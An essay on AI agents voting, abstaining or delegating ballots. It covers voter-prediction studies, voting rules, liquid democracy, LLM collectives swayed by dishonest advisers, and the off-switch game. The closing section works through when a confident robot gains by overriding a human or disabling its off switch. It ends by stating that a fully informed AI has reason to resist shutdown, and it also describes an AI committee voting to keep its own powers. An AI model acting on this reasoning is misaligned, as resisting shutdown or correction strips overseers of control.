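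Removing demographic details from voter profiles sometimes reduces a model's error in predicting how groups vote. When Qi and colleagues removed gender, the largest error for a gender group fell by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama. Removing education cut Claude's largest error for an education group by 64%. Removing race, however, raised the average group error by more than 40%. None of these changes lowered individual accuracy. The likely explanation is that the models exaggerate how differently men and women or graduates and non-graduates vote, while race adds information about American voters that the rest of the profile lacks.

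Telling the model to be fair didn't reduce the errors, and in one case it doubled a group's error. Fairness in hiring often means treating groups alike, but groups vote differently, so a forecast that predicts the same votes for each group misrepresents them.

### Virtual democracy and the choice of voting rule

Virtual democracy turns predicted preferences into decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which predates today's language models, describes the method. People first choose between options in example cases, and a learning algorithm uses those choices to build a model of each person's preferences. When a new case comes up, the system predicts how each person would rank the options and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

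Kahng and colleagues developed their version with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisation gets each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each judged about 100 pairs of possible recipients, using seven facts about each recipient, such as its distance from the donor and the date of its last donation. The resulting models predicted such comparisons correctly about 90% of the time. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists self-driving cars and kidney exchange as other areas where researchers have applied the idea.

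The voting rule matters when there are many options and predictions are imperfect. Kahng and colleagues assume that the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of pairs of options it puts in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the noise, so rankings with more errors are less likely. A prediction then correctly orders two options that are neighbours in someone's true ranking with probability 1/(1 + φ), and it correctly orders options further apart more often.

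The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, provably withstands this kind of error. If one option's average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that noise reverses them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that must follow the head-to-head majorities whenever those form a consistent order, such as Copeland's rule and Ranked Pairs, can fail even when the majorities are large.

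For example, suppose 100 residents rank five sites for the playground and φ is 0.25, so the models correctly order sites ranked next to each other 80% of the time.

| Residents | True ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 55 | Park, Quay, Hill, Mill, Field |
| 45 | Quay, Hill, Mill, Field, Park |

In the residents' true rankings, Park beats Quay by 55 to 45. The models will wrongly swap the two for about 11 of the 55 residents who rank Park just above Quay, but almost never for the other 45, who rank Quay first and Park last. Quay therefore beats Park by about 56 to 44 in the predicted rankings. Under the Borda count, Quay's true score is 345 and Park's is 220. Each swap takes a point from Park and gives one to Quay, so Quay stays ahead.

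But the Borda count would have picked Quay even with perfect information, although 55 residents, a majority, put Park first. Kahng and colleagues show that the rule reaches the same answer on predicted rankings as on true ones, but a town that believes in head-to-head majorities may not want that answer. When there are only two options, as in the school vote, switching between the Borda count and majority rule changes nothing because they are the same.

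The proof also assumes that each voter's errors are independent random noise. If every model wrongly moves Hill up two places, Hill gains two points per voter, and adding more voters will not cancel the error. The group errors that Qi and colleagues found are of this kind, so the theorem offers little protection against them.

### People who haven't decided

Most of the Brazilian and food-bank data come from choices between two options, which hide how often people are undecided. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. Sixty participants had to choose one. Another 62 could instead say they would flip a coin, and they did so 30% of the time.

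| How to count the answers | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Everyone has to choose | 83.4% |
| Coin-flip answers allowed, then dropped | 88.7% |
| Coin-flip answers allowed, then split half and half | 77.3% |

Dropping the undecided answers makes the majority look too large, and splitting them makes it look too small. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the undecided respondents would have picked the more popular patient when pressed to choose. Undecided people can therefore still lean toward one patient, and in a closer contest the choice between these methods could change the winner.

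People may also be undecided because they see little difference between the options, dislike both, like both, find each better in some respect, or don't want the responsibility. McElfresh and colleagues model these reasons separately. In one model, a person is undecided when the difference in value between the options falls below a threshold. In another, the person decides only if one option is sufficiently better on every feature.

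A forced-choice poll could record two residents as mild supporters of keeping a school when one hardly cares about it and the other is torn between the school, which her son attends, and her mother's care home. The first may stay at home on voting day, and the second may vote either way after talking to a neighbour. An AI system predicting their votes would need to know the reason for each resident's mild support.

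### What people tell an AI proxy

If an AI proxy votes for people, they may choose what to tell it with the result in mind. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a proxy. A proxy begins with a general guess about what people want and learns more as its owner reveals more. On average, it ends up asking for

λ × the owner's preference + (1 − λ) × the general guess,

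where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the owner reveals more. The decision is the average of what the two proxies ask for, and revealing information takes effort.

Suppose Alice and Bob are setting a budget on a scale from 0 to 100, and the general guess is 50. Alice wants 90 and reveals enough to make λ equal to 0.8, so her proxy votes for 82. Bob wants 60. If he reveals nothing, his proxy votes for 50 and the decision is the average of the two votes, 66. If he also raised λ to 0.8, his proxy would vote for 58 and the decision would be 70, which is further from what he wants. He therefore reveals nothing, and the decision is well below 75, the average of what they want.

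Now suppose Bob wants 20. If he stays silent, the decision is again 66, but if he reveals as much as Alice, it falls to 54, close to their true average of 55. The model's main finding is that people whose preferences conflict reveal more, so their proxies represent them better, while people who mostly agree reveal less because they rely on each other to do it. Compared with people taking part themselves, proxies never reduce the total distance between the decision and what people want, but they can still be worthwhile when taking part is burdensome.

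Alice and Bob withhold information, but they don't lie. Under the same averaging rule, Bob could benefit from lying, because if the proxies believed them both, he could move the decision from 55 to 45 by claiming to want 0. In a yes-or-no vote where each proxy casts one ballot, he has no reason to lie, since a false report could only make his own proxy vote against what he wants.

### Predicting with a sparse model

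The coffee robot has a lot of data about a few people, but almost all of it concerns coffee. In Peng and colleagues' tests, even 500 answers about a person barely improved accuracy on new topics. The food-bank models did well after about 100 comparisons per person, but those comparisons were all on the same question the models later had to answer. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save, in which each person made only 13 comparisons. That was too few to model individuals accurately, so the experiment used one model per country.

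A robot with little relevant data will fill the gaps with its own assumptions. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal data than to those of the people they were meant to copy. If that is true of the robot, voting for the predicted winner could amount to voting for its own view. It can check by repeating the forecast without any information about the residents. If the result barely changes, the original forecast drew little on the residents' views.

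Asking people directly is a better remedy. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average answer of ten people, so a poll of 30 randomly chosen residents could easily be more accurate.

The robot can also combine the two. Suppose it predicts all 1,000 votes, asks 100 residents at random how they will vote, and shifts its total by the average error it finds among them. If they answer honestly, this removes any lean on average. What remains is sampling error. Each person's prediction error is 0, +1 or −1, so a model with accuracy *r* has an error variance of at most 1 − *r* per person, while a plain poll on an evenly split question has a variance of 0.25. With a model that is right 85% of the time, the 100 answers are worth at least

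100 × 0.25/0.15 ≈ 167

answers in a plain poll. At 75%, the model adds nothing if its errors are balanced, and below that the correction makes the poll worse. Several of the models in the Brazilian study fell below 75% even after training on the same kind of choice. The coffee robot has had no such training on schools, so it should probably go by the poll alone.

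## Passing the vote to better-informed systems

If the coffee robot can neither judge the school question nor forecast the vote, it may still know of AI systems that can. Finally, Dearnaley suggests that the robot delegate its ballot to a committee of the AIs that know most about human values, which would vote as its proxy.

The case for delegation is that a ballot has the same weight whoever fills it in, so a better judge makes better use of it. The three residents are each right 70% of the time, and their group decisions are right 78.4% of the time. A robot that is right 60% of the time would make those decisions worse by casting its own vote. Delegating to an independent proxy that is right 80% of the time would raise the group's accuracy to 81.55%, and a robot that abstains gives up that improvement.

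The argument works only on the values reading, since on the ballot reading no extra ballot can improve the result.

### A committee or a crowd

A committee can be a better judge than any of its members. Five experts who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach a correct majority with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.9421.

If this committee casts the robot's ballot, the three residents' decision is right 86.0% of the time. But the committee is more accurate than a single expert only because its members judge independently. If the five experts always make the same mistakes, the committee is right 80% of the time, the same as a single expert. If they share one judgement on half of all questions and judge independently on the rest, the committee is right 87.1% of the time.

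Whether a group should delegate also depends on how independent its own members are. Suppose 1,001 AIs vote among themselves on what would serve the town, and each is right 55% of the time. If their errors are independent, their majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Handing every ballot to the committee of independent experts would lower that to 94.2% and raise the chance of a wrong decision from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 17.

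If the 1,001 AIs are copies of one model, they all vote the same way and are right only 55% of the time. They should delegate, but this helps only if more than half of them do. If 500 delegate, the 501 that vote still decide the outcome, and accuracy stays at 55%. Accuracy rises to 94.2% once 501 delegate.

Every agent in both groups is a far worse judge than the committee, so an agent can't decide whether to delegate just by comparing itself with the committee. It also has to consider what the group loses when its members stop voting.

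### How many votes a committee deserves

With independent voters, the best arrangement is usually for a few to delegate and the rest to vote. The right number follows from the odds. Suppose each voter has competence *p* and one side leads by *m* votes. Opposing ballots cancel in pairs, so the odds that the leading side is right are [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^*m*. A committee with competence *c* should overturn that lead only if its own odds are better:

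*c*/(1 − *c*) > [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^*m*.

The committee of independent experts has odds of about 16 to 1 of being right. If residents are right 70% of the time, a three-vote lead has odds of 12.7 to 1 and a four-vote lead 29.6 to 1. The committee should therefore be able to overturn a lead of three votes but not four.

Taking logarithms gives each voter an ideal weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that these weights give a group whose members err independently the best chance of being right, and Strnad builds on their result. The table converts the weights into numbers of ordinary ballots.

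| Competence of the proxy | Ballots it deserves if residents are right 70% of the time | Ballots it deserves if residents are right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| 94.2% | 3.3 | 13.9 |
| 99% | 5.4 | 22.9 |

In the group of 1,001 independent AIs, about 14 should therefore delegate their votes to the committee, and the rest should vote themselves. This lowers the chance of a wrong decision from about 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 2,800, which is better than if they all voted or all delegated.

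If 20 robots in a town of 101 residents all delegate their votes to the committee, they can easily give it too much weight. If the residents are each right 70% of the time, they almost never reach the wrong decision by themselves. When the committee casts the robots' 20 votes, the town is wrong about once in 1,100 decisions. The robots would do better to delegate three ballots and leave 17 blank.

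### Casting part of a vote

Strnad shows that voters could reach the ideal weights through partial abstention, without naming a proxy. Each voter casts a fraction of a vote in proportion to their weight and abstains on the rest. They only need to agree on a scale beforehand. If a full vote stands for a weight of 4, the weight of someone who is right 98.2% of the time, then someone who is right 70% of the time casts 21% of a vote, someone who is right 60% of the time casts 10%, and someone who does no better than chance abstains entirely.

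A scale that is too low gives the most competent voters too little weight, but the loss is tiny if the group sets the scale high. If a full vote has a weight of 20, a voter competent enough to reach that limit is wrong about twice in a billion decisions.

Partial abstention would work for the coffee robot even if the residents kept casting whole votes. The robot has a competence of 0.6 and the residents 0.7, so its vote should count for about half of one of theirs. Half a vote can break a tie but can't overturn a one-vote lead. The robot could therefore improve the result when an even number of residents vote without making it worse when an odd number do, and it wouldn't need to know whether the number was even or odd.

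Weights are harder to set when voters share errors. Strnad imagines 3,000 voters who are each right 52.5% of the time and one better judge who is right 73.1% of the time. If their errors are independent, weighted voting is right 99.7% of the time. If the 3,000 all rely on the same internet post, together they deserve only as much weight as one of them. A group that weights them as independent voters will follow the post, since even eleven of them would outweigh the better judge. It will then be right 52.5% of the time, instead of the 73.1% it would get by following her.

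The remedy is for each of the 3,000 to cast only 1/3,000 of their vote and abstain on the rest. To do this, they need to know how many others relied on the post, and people rarely know that. Copies of an AI model are an unusual case, because the manufacturer may know exactly how many robots are on the electoral roll. Twenty identical robots with a competence of 0.6 deserve just under half a vote between them, so each should cast about 1/42 of a vote. The count is much less clear for different models that learned from overlapping data.

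Strnad assumes that all voters want the correct outcome and know exactly how likely they are to find it. He chose these favourable conditions to see which voting methods fail even then. Partial abstention works under them, but that is only weak evidence that it would work for a town. The coffee robot would also need rules that let it split its ballot.

### Passing votes along a chain

In liquid democracy, voters can cast their ballot or pass it to another voter, who can pass it on again. If the coffee robot delegates to the library's robot, which delegates to the school board's, the school board's robot casts three ballots. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes how the German and Swedish Pirate Parties have used the system for internal decisions and how Google tried it for three years on minor questions among its staff.

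A voter in such a system usually knows only a few of the others. A local delegation rule uses only what a voter knows about its acquaintances, such as which of them are better judges than itself. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, summarise a theorem by Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia. It shows that if the network of acquaintances can have any shape, no local rule can be at least as accurate as direct voting in every case and more accurate in some.

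Two simple networks illustrate the difficulty. In the first, 1,000 robots are split into pairs that know only each other, with one robot in each pair having a competence of 0.4 and the other 0.6. If they all vote, the majority is right half the time. If the weaker robot in each pair delegates to its partner, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. In the second network, 1,000 robots with a competence of 0.6 all know one robot with a competence of 0.8 and no others. If they all vote, the majority is almost certain to be right, but if the 1,000 all delegate to that robot, accuracy drops to 80%.

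In both networks, a robot deciding whether to delegate sees a single acquaintance that is better by 0.2. It can't see whether 999 others are about to choose the same proxy, so any rule that has it delegate helps in the first network and does harm in the second.

Halpern and co-authors found more favourable results for delegation in complete networks, where everyone can delegate to anyone. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) describes work with similar findings. If voters choose their delegates independently, with only a mild preference for better judges, no delegate collects too many votes and delegation is at least as accurate as direct voting. Robots of the same make are unlikely to meet this condition, because they would all tend to choose the same committee.

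Gilbert and colleagues add a problem that arises when voters have to delegate before some information arrives. Suppose an auditor will report on the school's finances after the robots have delegated, and the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. One robot is always right if the report is accurate, but only 40% of the time if it is misleading. All the others are right 60% of the time either way. The first robot is right 70% of the time on average. If everyone delegates to whoever is better on average, that robot decides alone, and the group is also right 70% of the time. If everyone voted instead, accuracy would approach 100% as the group grew.

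Most of this loss comes from giving every ballot to one robot. Accuracy would also fall to 70% if that robot were right 70% of the time whatever the report said. A second example in the same paper isolates the problem with averages. Half of the voters are right 60% of the time whether or not the report is accurate. The others are always right if it is accurate and right 30% of the time if it isn't, so they average 65%.

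If a large group of this kind votes directly, it succeeds when the report is accurate and fails when it is misleading. The result is the same if the voters pair up and delegate to the partner with the better average. But if each voter with the 65% average delegates to a steadier partner with a 60% average, the group is almost certain to be right in both cases.

Gilbert and colleagues' safest rule is to delegate only to someone who would be a better judge by a set margin, whatever the news turned out to be. This might exclude everyone, so they also consider a looser rule that accepts a proxy who is much better in one case and slightly worse in the other.

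The looser rule can create loops if it allows too large a loss. Suppose one robot is right 90% of the time if the report is accurate and 60% if it is misleading, and another has the opposite record. If a robot may accept a 30-point loss in one case for a 30-point gain in the other, the two may delegate to each other, and neither votes. Gilbert and colleagues prove that no loops can form if the product of the two required gains is greater than the product of the two tolerated losses. They assume that voters can tell who would be better in each case, and do not explain how voters would learn this.

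### How people use delegation

Mooers and colleagues study groups in which everyone wants the same outcome and knows who the experts are. Each non-expert also knows how reliable their own information is, which can range from no better than a coin toss to as good as an expert's. In theory, if there are at least two non-experts, there is always a pattern of delegation that beats having everyone vote and that nobody has a reason to depart from, but the same is not guaranteed for abstention. Which works better depends on the size of the group, the number of experts and how much the others know.

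The experiment to test this had 300 participants, mostly students, who took part over Zoom. A computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box, then sent each participant a message naming a colour, along with the chance that the message was right. That chance was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for everyone else. The group then chose a box by majority vote. In some rounds, non-experts could pass their vote to an expert picked at random, and in others they could abstain.

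The table shows how often each group would choose the right box in theory, with the share of non-experts who should delegate or abstain in brackets.

| Group | Everyone votes | Best use of delegation | Best use of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 expert | 71.7% | 73.1% (22% delegate) | 72.4% (40% abstain) |
| 15 people, 3 experts | 83.2% | 84.3% (16% delegate) | 84.9% (40% abstain) |

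In the group of five, only people whose message is less than 54.3% reliable should delegate. Someone with a 60% message should vote, even though the expert's message is 70% reliable, because an independent opinion helps the group more than a second copy of the expert's. If all four non-experts delegate, the group is right 70% of the time, less often than if everyone had voted.

The participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have, but abstained about as often as predicted. The effect on decisions was harder to measure, because delegation and voting by everyone led to the same choice more than 70% of the time. The researchers therefore used the participants' choices to simulate each experiment 100,000 times, and looked only at decisions where the methods disagreed. Voting by everyone was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulated experiments with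 groups of five and 67% of those with groups of fifteen. It was right more often than abstention in only 44% of those with groups of five and 31% of those with groups of fifteen.

These percentages make the difference look larger than it is. In the most common result for groups of five, delegation was right in about 46% of the disagreements and voting by everyone was right in 54%. For groups of this size, voting by everyone beat delegation in 85% of simulations based on one version of the experiment, but in only 55% of those based on the other.

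Mooers and colleagues suspected that the exact percentages had encouraged people to delegate, because someone who sees 55% next to the expert's 70% tends to compare the two numbers and forget that others may be delegating too. They ran a second experiment without percentages, in which 550 people online watched 300 dots for one second and reported whether a small share of them was drifting left or right. The experts were the 20% of each group who had done best on recent rounds.

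People still delegated much more than they abstained, more than twice as much in groups of five. When the methods disagreed, voting by everyone did better than delegation in 87% of the simulated experiments with groups of five, 97% with groups of 15 and 95% with groups of 125. It did better than abstention in 58%, 69% and 48%, respectively.

The experts in the second experiment were only about four or five percentage points more accurate than the rest, so these results are little guide to delegating to a committee that is far more accurate than everyone else. Mooers and colleagues calculate such a case, where the expert in a group of five is right 90% of the time and the others between 50% and 70%. Delegation then improves accuracy by 14% over having everyone vote, but abstention improves it by almost exactly the same amount.

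Abstention does so well in that example because the expert also votes, and the expert's ballot counts for more when others abstain. If the committee of AIs has no ballot of its own, its knowledge can affect the result only if a voter delegates to it.

An AI that can do the arithmetic might avoid the participants' mistake, but following Dearnaley's instruction could lead it to make the same one. A robot that defers to the most accurate available model of human values delegates whenever the committee is more accurate than it is, so if every robot follows the instruction, they all delegate.

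### Recognising a committee worth trusting

A robot that abstains doesn't need to know anything about the other voters as individuals. Strnad points out that abstaining has the same effect as sharing one's vote among everyone who votes, in proportion to the votes they already have, so it leaves their relative weights unchanged. Choosing a proxy changes those weights, and choosing well requires a separate skill that Strnad calls delegative competence, which the coffee robot may lack.

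Voters seem to take account of what others know. McMurray (2025), in *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?*, used surveys from 19 American presidential election years between 1948 and 2020, in which interviewers rated how much each person knew about politics. Among people with the same rating, those in states and years with better-informed voters were less likely to vote. If a tenth of the other voters moved from a low rating to a high one, a person's chance of voting fell by 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The pattern was similar when people already voting for president chose whether to vote for Congress on the same ballot.

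McMurray concludes that voters trust each other to share their aims, because an opponent's knowledge is no reason to let the opponent decide. The surveys didn't measure whether people shared aims, so this conclusion depends on the swing voter's curse being the right explanation. He controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes, but accepts that some other factor could still produce the pattern.

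The premise matters to the robot whatever the surveys show. Knowledge is a reason to defer only if the better-informed party wants the same thing, and a committee that understood the residents perfectly but wanted something else would be the worst possible proxy. Suppose a well-intentioned committee picks the option that serves residents 94.2% of the time, and an ill-intentioned one does so only 5.8% of the time. If *t* is the probability that the committee is well-intentioned, its expected competence is

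0.942*t* + 0.058(1 − *t*).

If a robot adds one ballot to those of an odd number of residents who are right 70% of the time, it needs a proxy with a competence above 0.7, so *t* must be above about 73%. Greater expertise barely lowers this threshold, because *t* would have to be above 70% even if the committee knew the right answer every time.

The robot could check the committee's record, but it would need many cases. Even if a committee has been right on 56 of 70 past questions, or 80%, a judge with a competence of 0.7 would have about a 4% chance of doing at least as well. It would be hard to find 70 questions about human values that have agreed answers. A good record is also weak evidence of good aims, since an ill-intentioned committee that knew it was being tested could answer every question honestly.

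*Better Collective Decisions via Uncertainty Reduction* (Alouf-Heffetz, Bulteau and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple rule that a poorly informed agent could apply. An agent is willing to delegate to another if the two agree on every issue they are both certain about and the other is certain about more issues. The coffee robot could check whether the committee knows who hates interruptions before ten, and refuse to delegate if the committee gets this wrong.

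The rule would catch some bad proxies, but it treats certainty as knowledge, so a committee that was confidently wrong about schools would pass. The robot can also check the committee only on issues the robot understands, such as coffee. Agreement about coffee is weak evidence that the committee has good intentions towards the school, especially if it has nothing to gain from lying there.

Chains of delegation can also defeat the rule. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues give an example in which the first agent is certain that it opposes a proposal, the second is unsure, and the third is certain that it supports it. The first would never delegate to the third, but it may delegate to the second. The second may then pass both votes to the third, so the first agent's vote supports a proposal it opposes. A robot could prevent this by forbidding its proxy to pass its vote on.

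An outside planner who knew everyone's interests could try to arrange better delegations, but finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Practical methods exist when there are few voters or few issues.

Dearnaley expects competent, well-intentioned expert AIs to agree on most questions about human values but to disagree on the details still under research, even after considering one another's opinions. The questions put to a vote are likely to be among the disputed ones. The robot would then have to choose between experts on a question it doesn't understand, or accept the majority view among them.

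The reliability of that majority depends on its size. If five independent experts are each right 80% of the time, the odds that a 5–0 vote is right are 1,024 to 1, while the odds for a 3–2 vote are only 4 to 1, no better than for a single expert. A proxy that casts the same full ballot in both cases discards this information. It could instead cast a full ballot when the committee is unanimous, and abstain or cast a partial ballot when it is split.

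### Shared errors and group pressure

Dearnaley also imagines his experts studying the same evidence, which makes their errors less independent. If that evidence is misleading, it may mislead them all, and their committee's accuracy will be closer to 80% than to 94.2%.

Agreement between today's models can be much weaker evidence than agreement between good independent judges. On one set of exam questions, the four models on the *LLMs as a Jury* panel were right only 70% of the time when they all agreed. On yes-or-no questions, four independent judges would be about as accurate when unanimous even if each was right only 55% of the time.

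Experts who start with independent views can lose that independence by talking to each other. If four members of the committee copy whoever speaks first, the committee is right 80% of the time, the same as a single member. Discussion can also help. Strnad notes that if every member learns all the information, any one of them can make the best possible decision, but if one piece of information spreads more easily than the rest, it can drown out the others.

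*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a group can sway a language model. In each trial, one model read the answers and arguments of five others, then gave a final answer. The researchers secretly told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools, and all had a correct answer.

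With five honest advisers, the deciding model did about as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models also stayed about as accurate with one or two dishonest advisers. Accuracy fell sharply when three of the five argued for a wrong answer, and when all five did, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, was similarly vulnerable.

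Accuracy also fell as a single dishonest adviser's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, even though the longer arguments were no more correct. More capable models were more persuasive when they argued for the wrong answer. In several tasks, the larger Qwen2.5 model misled deciding models from its own family more than GPT-4o did, which suggests that models are more easily persuaded by similar models. Members of a committee built from one family could therefore share errors from training and reinforce them in discussion.

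The models that Ko and colleagues name, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are well behind today's best, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The dishonest advisers had also been told to mislead, unlike the members of an honest committee. Still, the experiment gives the robot a reason to prefer a committee whose members record their votes before they see each other's. The robot should also be careful in choosing its proxy, since it might be persuaded by whichever system sends it the longest argument.

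### Who makes the decision

Even if the robot finds an excellent committee, delegating has a drawback, because it gives other AIs some of the decision. If the robot abstained instead, under rules that ignore missing votes, the decision would stay with the residents.

Suppose 101 residents are each right 55% of the time. Voting alone, they reach the right decision about 84% of the time. If twenty robots delegate their votes to the committee, which is right 94.2% of the time, the town's accuracy rises to about 95%. But the committee's choice now wins whenever the residents' margin is under 20 votes, even if most of them disagree with it. In a town like this, the margin is that small in more than four decisions out of five.

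Whether the robots abstain or delegate matters most if they have misjudged the committee. An ill-intentioned committee would have no votes if the robots abstained, but with their 20 votes it could decide most questions in the town while the residents went on voting as usual.

Delegation also leaves fewer people to influence for anyone who wants to sway the vote. Li and Pournaras report that delegated votes have become heavily concentrated among a few people, both on LiquidFeedback, a platform for liquid democracy, and in organisations that vote with digital tokens. Outsiders can then put pressure on those few. In 2016, for example, members of the US Electoral College received death threats intended to change or block their votes. For AI delegates, Li and Pournaras warn that if many voters choose the same model, a single failure or bias affects all their votes.

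A popular delegate can change the result by not voting. Li and Pournaras give an example with ten voters, six of whom prefer the same option. Several voters delegate to one person who then abstains, so five ballots are lost and the other option wins. Li and Pournaras propose that voters rank backup delegates and add a ballot of their own, to be used if every delegate fails. They would also keep delegations secret until the count, so that people don't choose delegates for their popularity. In experiments based on real voting data, their system reduced the share of votes lost from 26% to 3% when important delegates failed. For the coffee robot, the sensible fallback would be a blank ballot, since it wanted to avoid using its own view.

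These measures protect the votes from accidents and outside pressure, but the committee still controls every vote it receives. The robots could limit its power by delegating fewer ballots. If each resident has a 0.55 chance of being right, accuracy alone would justify giving the committee about 14 votes, but a town that wanted to keep control might allow it only two or three.

Alternatively, the robots could abstain and pass on the committee's advice. If the committee explains why it thinks the school should close, residents can check its reasons and decide for themselves. This uses the committee's knowledge without giving it any votes. It works less well if most residents just follow the advice, because they would repeat the committee's mistakes, as with the readers of the misleading newspaper. But they could still ignore the committee next time.

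With delegated votes, the committee can make itself harder to remove. If the residents hold a vote on ending the arrangement and the committee casts its 20 ballots against the proposal, passing it takes 61 of the 101 residents instead of 51. A corrigible robot would therefore have to take its ballot back before any vote on the powers of AIs, and abstain.

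## Whether deference should last as the agent's model improves

An AI has two reasons to defer, and until now they have mostly led it to vote the same way. One is that somebody else knows better. The other is that people should keep control of their own affairs, and of the machines that work for them, even when a machine knows better. A robot that gives up its ballot before a vote on the powers of AIs is acting on the second reason, since it does so even if it knows which option would serve the town.

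While the coffee robot knows almost nothing about schools, it should abstain, both because the residents know more and so that people keep control. But suppose 20 robots of the same make have studied the town for ten years, and their shared judgement is now right 99% of the time. The 101 residents are each right 55% of the time, so their majority is right about 84% of the time. If the robots vote too, the result is right about 99% of the time. The robots then overrule the residents' majority in about 16 decisions out of 100, nearly always correctly. A robot that deferred only because it knew less should now vote, but one that deferred so that people would keep control should still abstain.

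Dearnaley relies on the first reason when he predicts that the coffee robot will defer to the most accurate model of human values available. Researchers have asked whether this kind of deference lasts as an agent learns, but they have mostly studied whether the agent lets people switch it off, not how it votes.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that wants what is best for a human but isn't sure whether its planned action is good for her. The robot can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

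Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5.

A human who never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for her is worth

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even if the robot is 99% confident that the action is good, waiting is worth 1.98 and acting is worth 1.95.

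Waiting helps because the human's choice depends on whether the action is good for her. If lightning cut the robot's power half the time, no matter how good the action was, waiting to see if it struck would be worth only 0.25.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.7 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 3 × *e* = 1.4 − 2.3*e*.

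This is more than 0.5 as long as *e* is below about 39%, so the robot should wait even for someone who is wrong a third of the time.

Once the robot has learned enough to be 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 1.95 and waiting is worth 1.98 − 2.01*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate. Acting is therefore better than waiting if she errs more than 1.5% of the time. If she errs 20% of the time, waiting is worth 1.58, and the robot gains 0.37 by overriding her.

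Waiting and acting lead to different results only if the human says no. The robot should therefore consider what it would learn from a no, much as a voter should consider only the cases where her ballot would decide the outcome. Suppose again that the human errs 20% of the time. If the robot began 70% sure, her no lowers its confidence to 37%, and the action is then worth about −1.2. If it began 99% sure, it treats her no as a probable mistake, even though she is just as reliable. Its confidence falls only to 96%, and the action is still worth about 1.8.

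A more realistic human errs less often when more is at stake. For that case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × (how strongly her approval responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

As the robot learns, its uncertainty σ² shrinks, and so does the benefit of waiting for the human to decide. But waiting still does some harm as long as the human sometimes overrules the robot by mistake.

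In some cases a robot clearly shouldn't defer to a human. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a clear task, and it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Designers could keep a robot deferential by making it less confident than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has.

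### From the off switch to the ballot

In an election, acting means voting on one's own view, and waiting means abstaining. An agent that abstained when it was a worse judge than the residents has a reason to vote once it becomes a better judge than they are.

The comparison fails in several ways. A robot that disables its switch decides the outcome alone, while a single ballot rarely changes the result. If one robot that is right 99% of the time joins the 101 residents, the group's accuracy rises by only about two percentage points. One voting robot therefore takes very little control from people, although twenty that always vote the same way take a good deal.

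In the game, the human also hears the robot's plan before she decides, but residents learn nothing about the robot's view from a blank ballot. A robot that published its view and its reasons before abstaining would be closer to the robot in the game that waits for the human's decision.

Voting is not disobedience either. If the council has given robots the vote, a robot can vote to close the school and still shut down as soon as it is told to. Abstaining and accepting shutdown are separate habits, and an AI could have either without the other. They overlap only when the vote is about the off switch or other powers over AIs.

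Finally, the game has one human with one set of values. When a town votes no, 51 people may have overruled 50 whose interests differ from theirs. The robot can't just estimate how often "the human" makes mistakes, because some apparent mistakes may reflect conflicts between voters' interests.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if there are other ways to find out, the robot may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what she wants and then choose for itself.

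In the example, suppose the robot could find out for certain whether the action is good, but doing so would reduce the payoff by *c*. Investigating would be worth 1.4 − *c*, compared with 1.4 − 2.3*e* for waiting, where *e* is the human's error rate. If the human errs 20% of the time, the robot should disable its switch and investigate whenever *c* is less than 0.46.

Once an AI has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The AI can also predict that it will reach this point, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still learning.

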